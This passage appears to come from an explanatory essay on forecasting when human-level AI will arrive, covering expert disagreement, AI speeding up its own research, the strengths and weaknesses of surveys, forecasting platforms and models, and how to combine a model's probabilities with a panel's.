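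Experts at AI companies and experts at universities also disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from both groups in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical that AI progress would become explosive. Yet 20 of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, which means many of the sceptics took the possibility seriously. With only 25 interviews, the difference between the two groups is suggestive at best.

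Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when human-level AI could be built.

### How much AI will speed up its own development

Two people can agree on what AI can do today and how much work remains, and still give dates more than a decade apart. Suppose both think that 20 years of research are left at the current pace. One expects the pace to stay the same and forecasts 20 years. The other expects AI to double the pace after two years and again every two years after that. In the first six years, the field would then complete $2 + 4 + 8 = 14$ years' worth of research, and the remaining six years' worth would take nine months at eight times the current pace. This person forecasts less than seven years.

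The AI Impacts surveys asked only about feedback that occurs after HLMI exists. The median researcher gave about even odds to the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years. On a separate question, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. These medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, though the forecast date for HLMI moved by 14 years.

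We can't tell from those answers how much the researchers expected AI to help develop HLMI, though such help could bring the date forward. Forecasters who model it explicitly tend to give earlier dates. Lifland and colleagues, for example, expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

### Weighing a panel's date against a model's

Sarma and colleagues compare the main ways of forecasting human-level AI and find serious weaknesses in all of them.

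| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Respondents know the field, and repeated questions show how opinion changes | Wording changes the answers, and nobody has a track record on AGI |
| Forecasting platforms | Quick to react, and accurate on well-defined short-range questions | Need a target that someone can check, which is usually easier to reach than AGI |
| Models based on computing power | Assumptions are open to inspection | Small changes to uncertain inputs can move the date by decades |
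| Extended trends | Start from measurements, and several trends can check each other | Can't foresee a breakthrough or a plateau, and developers may train for the test |
| Company spending | Companies risk their own money | Firms may spend out of fear of their rivals |

Surveys, forecasting platforms and models have all moved towards earlier dates. These methods are probably less independent than some people assume when they treat the shift as significant. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and people who build models all saw ChatGPT, and many of them read each other's forecasts. Their agreement is still some evidence, but if they have all misread the same new systems, they will all be wrong in the same direction.

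Before comparing a panel with a model, it helps to check that they predict the same thing. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts could be right about 2050 for all non-physical occupations, and Lifland and colleagues right about 2027 for AI research, if getting from AI research to all those occupations takes more than twenty years. Lifland and colleagues expect it to take much less. The disagreement is then mostly about how long that step takes, which data on the speed of AI research can't settle.

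Readers can see why a model gives its date, and they can change an input when new measurements arrive. With a panel, they can't tell whether the median member expects a missing idea, a shortage of chips or slow progress in one profession that is hard to automate. But panel members can take account of doubts that a model leaves out, including doubts about whether the model is right. The range of dates that a model produces usually reflects only uncertainty about its inputs, so it is often too narrow.

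When both predict the same event, it is better to combine their probabilities than their dates. If a reader gives the model a weight of $w$, the chance of the event by year $t$ is

$$F(t) = w\,F_{\text{model}}(t) + (1-w)\,F_{\text{panel}}(t)$$

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and a panel gives 10%. Someone who trusts them equally should put the chance at 40%, and someone who gives the model a weight of one third should put it at 30%. Averaging their median dates instead, say 2028 and 2050, would give 2039 and hide the substantial chance of a much earlier arrival.

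For the next two or three years, models based on recent measurements probably deserve more weight than panels. The models can soon be checked against new data, and Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. For later dates, a model has to extend its trends well beyond anything people have measured, so the case for trusting it over a panel is much weaker. A panel's median isn't very informative for those dates either, so its spread deserves more attention. Adamczewski recommends always quoting at least two points, such as the 20% chance by 2048 and the 80% chance by 2103, because a single year makes the respondents seem far more certain than they are.
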